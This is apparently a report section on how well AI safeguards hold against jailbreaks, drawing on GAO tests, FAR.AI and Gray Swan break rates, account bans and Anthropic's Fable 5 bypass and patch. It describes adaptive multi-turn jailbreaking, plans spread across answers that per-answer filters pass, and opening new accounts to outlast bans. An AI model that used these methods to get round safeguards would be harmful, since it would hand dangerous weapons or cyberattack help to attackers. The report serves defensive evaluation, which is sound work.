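GAO reports that the safeguards responded by refusing requests, removing text and suspending accounts, but that its investigators got around them with common techniques. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, adds that the investigators' first prompts, prepared from published sources, failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised as adaptive attackers, using each reply to decide what to ask next.

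GAO and FAR.AI set very different goals for their tests, which may explain why their results seem to contradict each other. A few weeks or months after GAO obtained plans from Claude and ChatGPT, Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, the flagship models of late June. FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance and had to work on three-quarters of the requests in a domain. GAO needed only one usable plan per platform, and a person could keep adjusting the conversation until it appeared. A system can therefore be very resistant to universal jailbreaks and still produce a usable plan for a patient user with one goal.

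OpenAI's reply to GAO suggests another reason. According to Brinsa, the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and judged that three fell short of its current policy. If that count is right, nearly every answer was acceptable on its own, although together they contained a plan. A filter that judges each answer separately could pass almost all of them while applying its rules correctly, and a second filter of the same kind would pass them too. The count comes from OpenAI, though, and the three bad answers may have contained the most dangerous details.

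GAO ran one scenario on each platform. It labelled the platforms A to D without revealing which company was which, so readers can't use the results to rank the companies. The results also don't show which layer failed, because a user who gets an answer after several refusals can't tell whether a filter missed the new wording, the model complied after repeated prompting, or no layer classified the final question as harmful.

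### Break rates for current models

The models that GAO and FAR.AI tested already have successors. Gray Swan, an AI security company, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often jailbreak attempts succeed against new releases. The tracker's November 2026 results include three models.

| Model | Chemical weapons, success per attempt | Biological weapons, success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
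| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

All three models did worse on biology than on chemistry, and they ranked in the same order in both. Safeguards that cover both domains would produce that matching order, but so would differences in each company's overall effort on safety.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models. In one that ended on 27 November, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. The attackers' skill also varied greatly. In the company's competition figures, only 1,179 of one group of 4,508 participants broke anything, although the group succeeded on 2.8% of its 5.7 million attempts.

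Low success rates per attempt can add up. If each attempt on GPT-6.2 Astra's chemical safeguards had an independent 1.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts would be about 50%. For Gemini 4 Neon, at 5.7% per attempt, it would be about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, because some requests are much harder to get answered than others and attackers learn as they go. The calculation still shows why the number of attempts a developer allows before stepping in matters.

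### Monitoring and bans as a reserve

AI developers could use account monitoring, bans and patches as a reserve, if they deploy them before an attacker has made much use of the gap. Anthropic said in 2025 that it also pays outsiders to report universal jailbreaks, hires firms to watch forums and black markets for signs of new ones, and keeps several rapid responses ready.

Bans can make it harder for an attacker to keep trying. In the example of GPT-6.2 Astra, suspending an account after 20 attempts would leave its owner with about a 25% chance of success. Four accounts would raise that to 68%, so a ban does much less if the user can open another account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the company may ban a user's other accounts and tries to detect new ones, but it gives no figures for how often the detection works.

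Most publicly documented bans came late. The Next Web reports that hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade to the model. Experts who read some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts, but only after the users had received answers. In the GAO tests, according to Brinsa, one company suspended the investigators' account only after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history a day later, and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error.

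This record probably understates how well monitoring works, because a ban that stops someone before they get anything useful seldom makes the news. Davies et al. and McKenzie et al. both expected bans to hamper large automated attacks, but neither team had tried to keep an ordinary account from being banned during an attack.

Monitoring should work best against attackers who are blocked many times before they succeed. The one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system took 30 hours to find, which leaves time to notice a suspicious account. GAO's investigators needed less than half as long, and most of their prompts to ChatGPT may not have triggered its filters, which would have left little for monitoring to detect.

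### Patches and the Fable 5 bypass

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with strong safeguards against help with cyberattacks. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that users soon bypassed them. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models for everyone.

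According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

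Anthropic considers the bypass minor. The technique got Fable 5 to find some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The company has an interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others can check it. The restriction did fail, as Schneier on Security said, but Anthropic may be right that little harm was possible.

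Anthropic had also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. An attacker who gets slightly past the boundary should reach only those requests. This is closer to military defense in depth than another filter would be, because the defender starts with ground it can give up. However, the classifiers also refuse some reasonable requests from ordinary users.

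The patch took more than two weeks, which would have been very slow for a reserve. Suspending the whole model closed the gap in the meantime, but a company can't take such an extreme measure every time someone finds a jailbreak. Anthropic has since begun setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports around the clock, and says it will start preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class.

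The episode also ran against the domino claim, because after one safeguard failed, the people responsible made the system stricter. Neither the reported bypass nor the 99% figure shows whether any other layer had become weaker. The figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and an attacker may find a variation that the new classifier does not recognise.

Other evidence shows that developers keep changing their safeguards, but it is less clear whether the changes work. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that models' scores on its test of biological safeguards shifted from one day to the next, and interpreted this as a sign that developers were adjusting filters around the models. Universal biological jailbreaks disappeared between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, which is a more convincing sign of repair, although the model itself also changed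 and the other domains did not improve.

A patch can reach every user at once, and unlike a reserve of tanks, using it in one place does not leave another unguarded. But it can't recover answers an attacker already has. Developers also have to decide which weaknesses to patch first. A draft scale from Anthropic rates cyber jailbreaks from 0 to 4, partly by how many different tasks they work on. Staff can raise a jailbreak's rating if it is much more dangerous when combined with others that are still open. That rule suits attacks that beat safeguards one at a time, because a weakness that looks harmless on its own may be the one an attacker still needs.

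To choose the right patch, a developer has to know which layer failed, and outside testers can help only if they can see inside the system. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails and access to its internal monitors. With that access, testers can run the same attack with and without each layer. Developers could also publish how often they suspend an account before its first harmful answer and how often only afterwards, which would show whether suspension usually comes in time.
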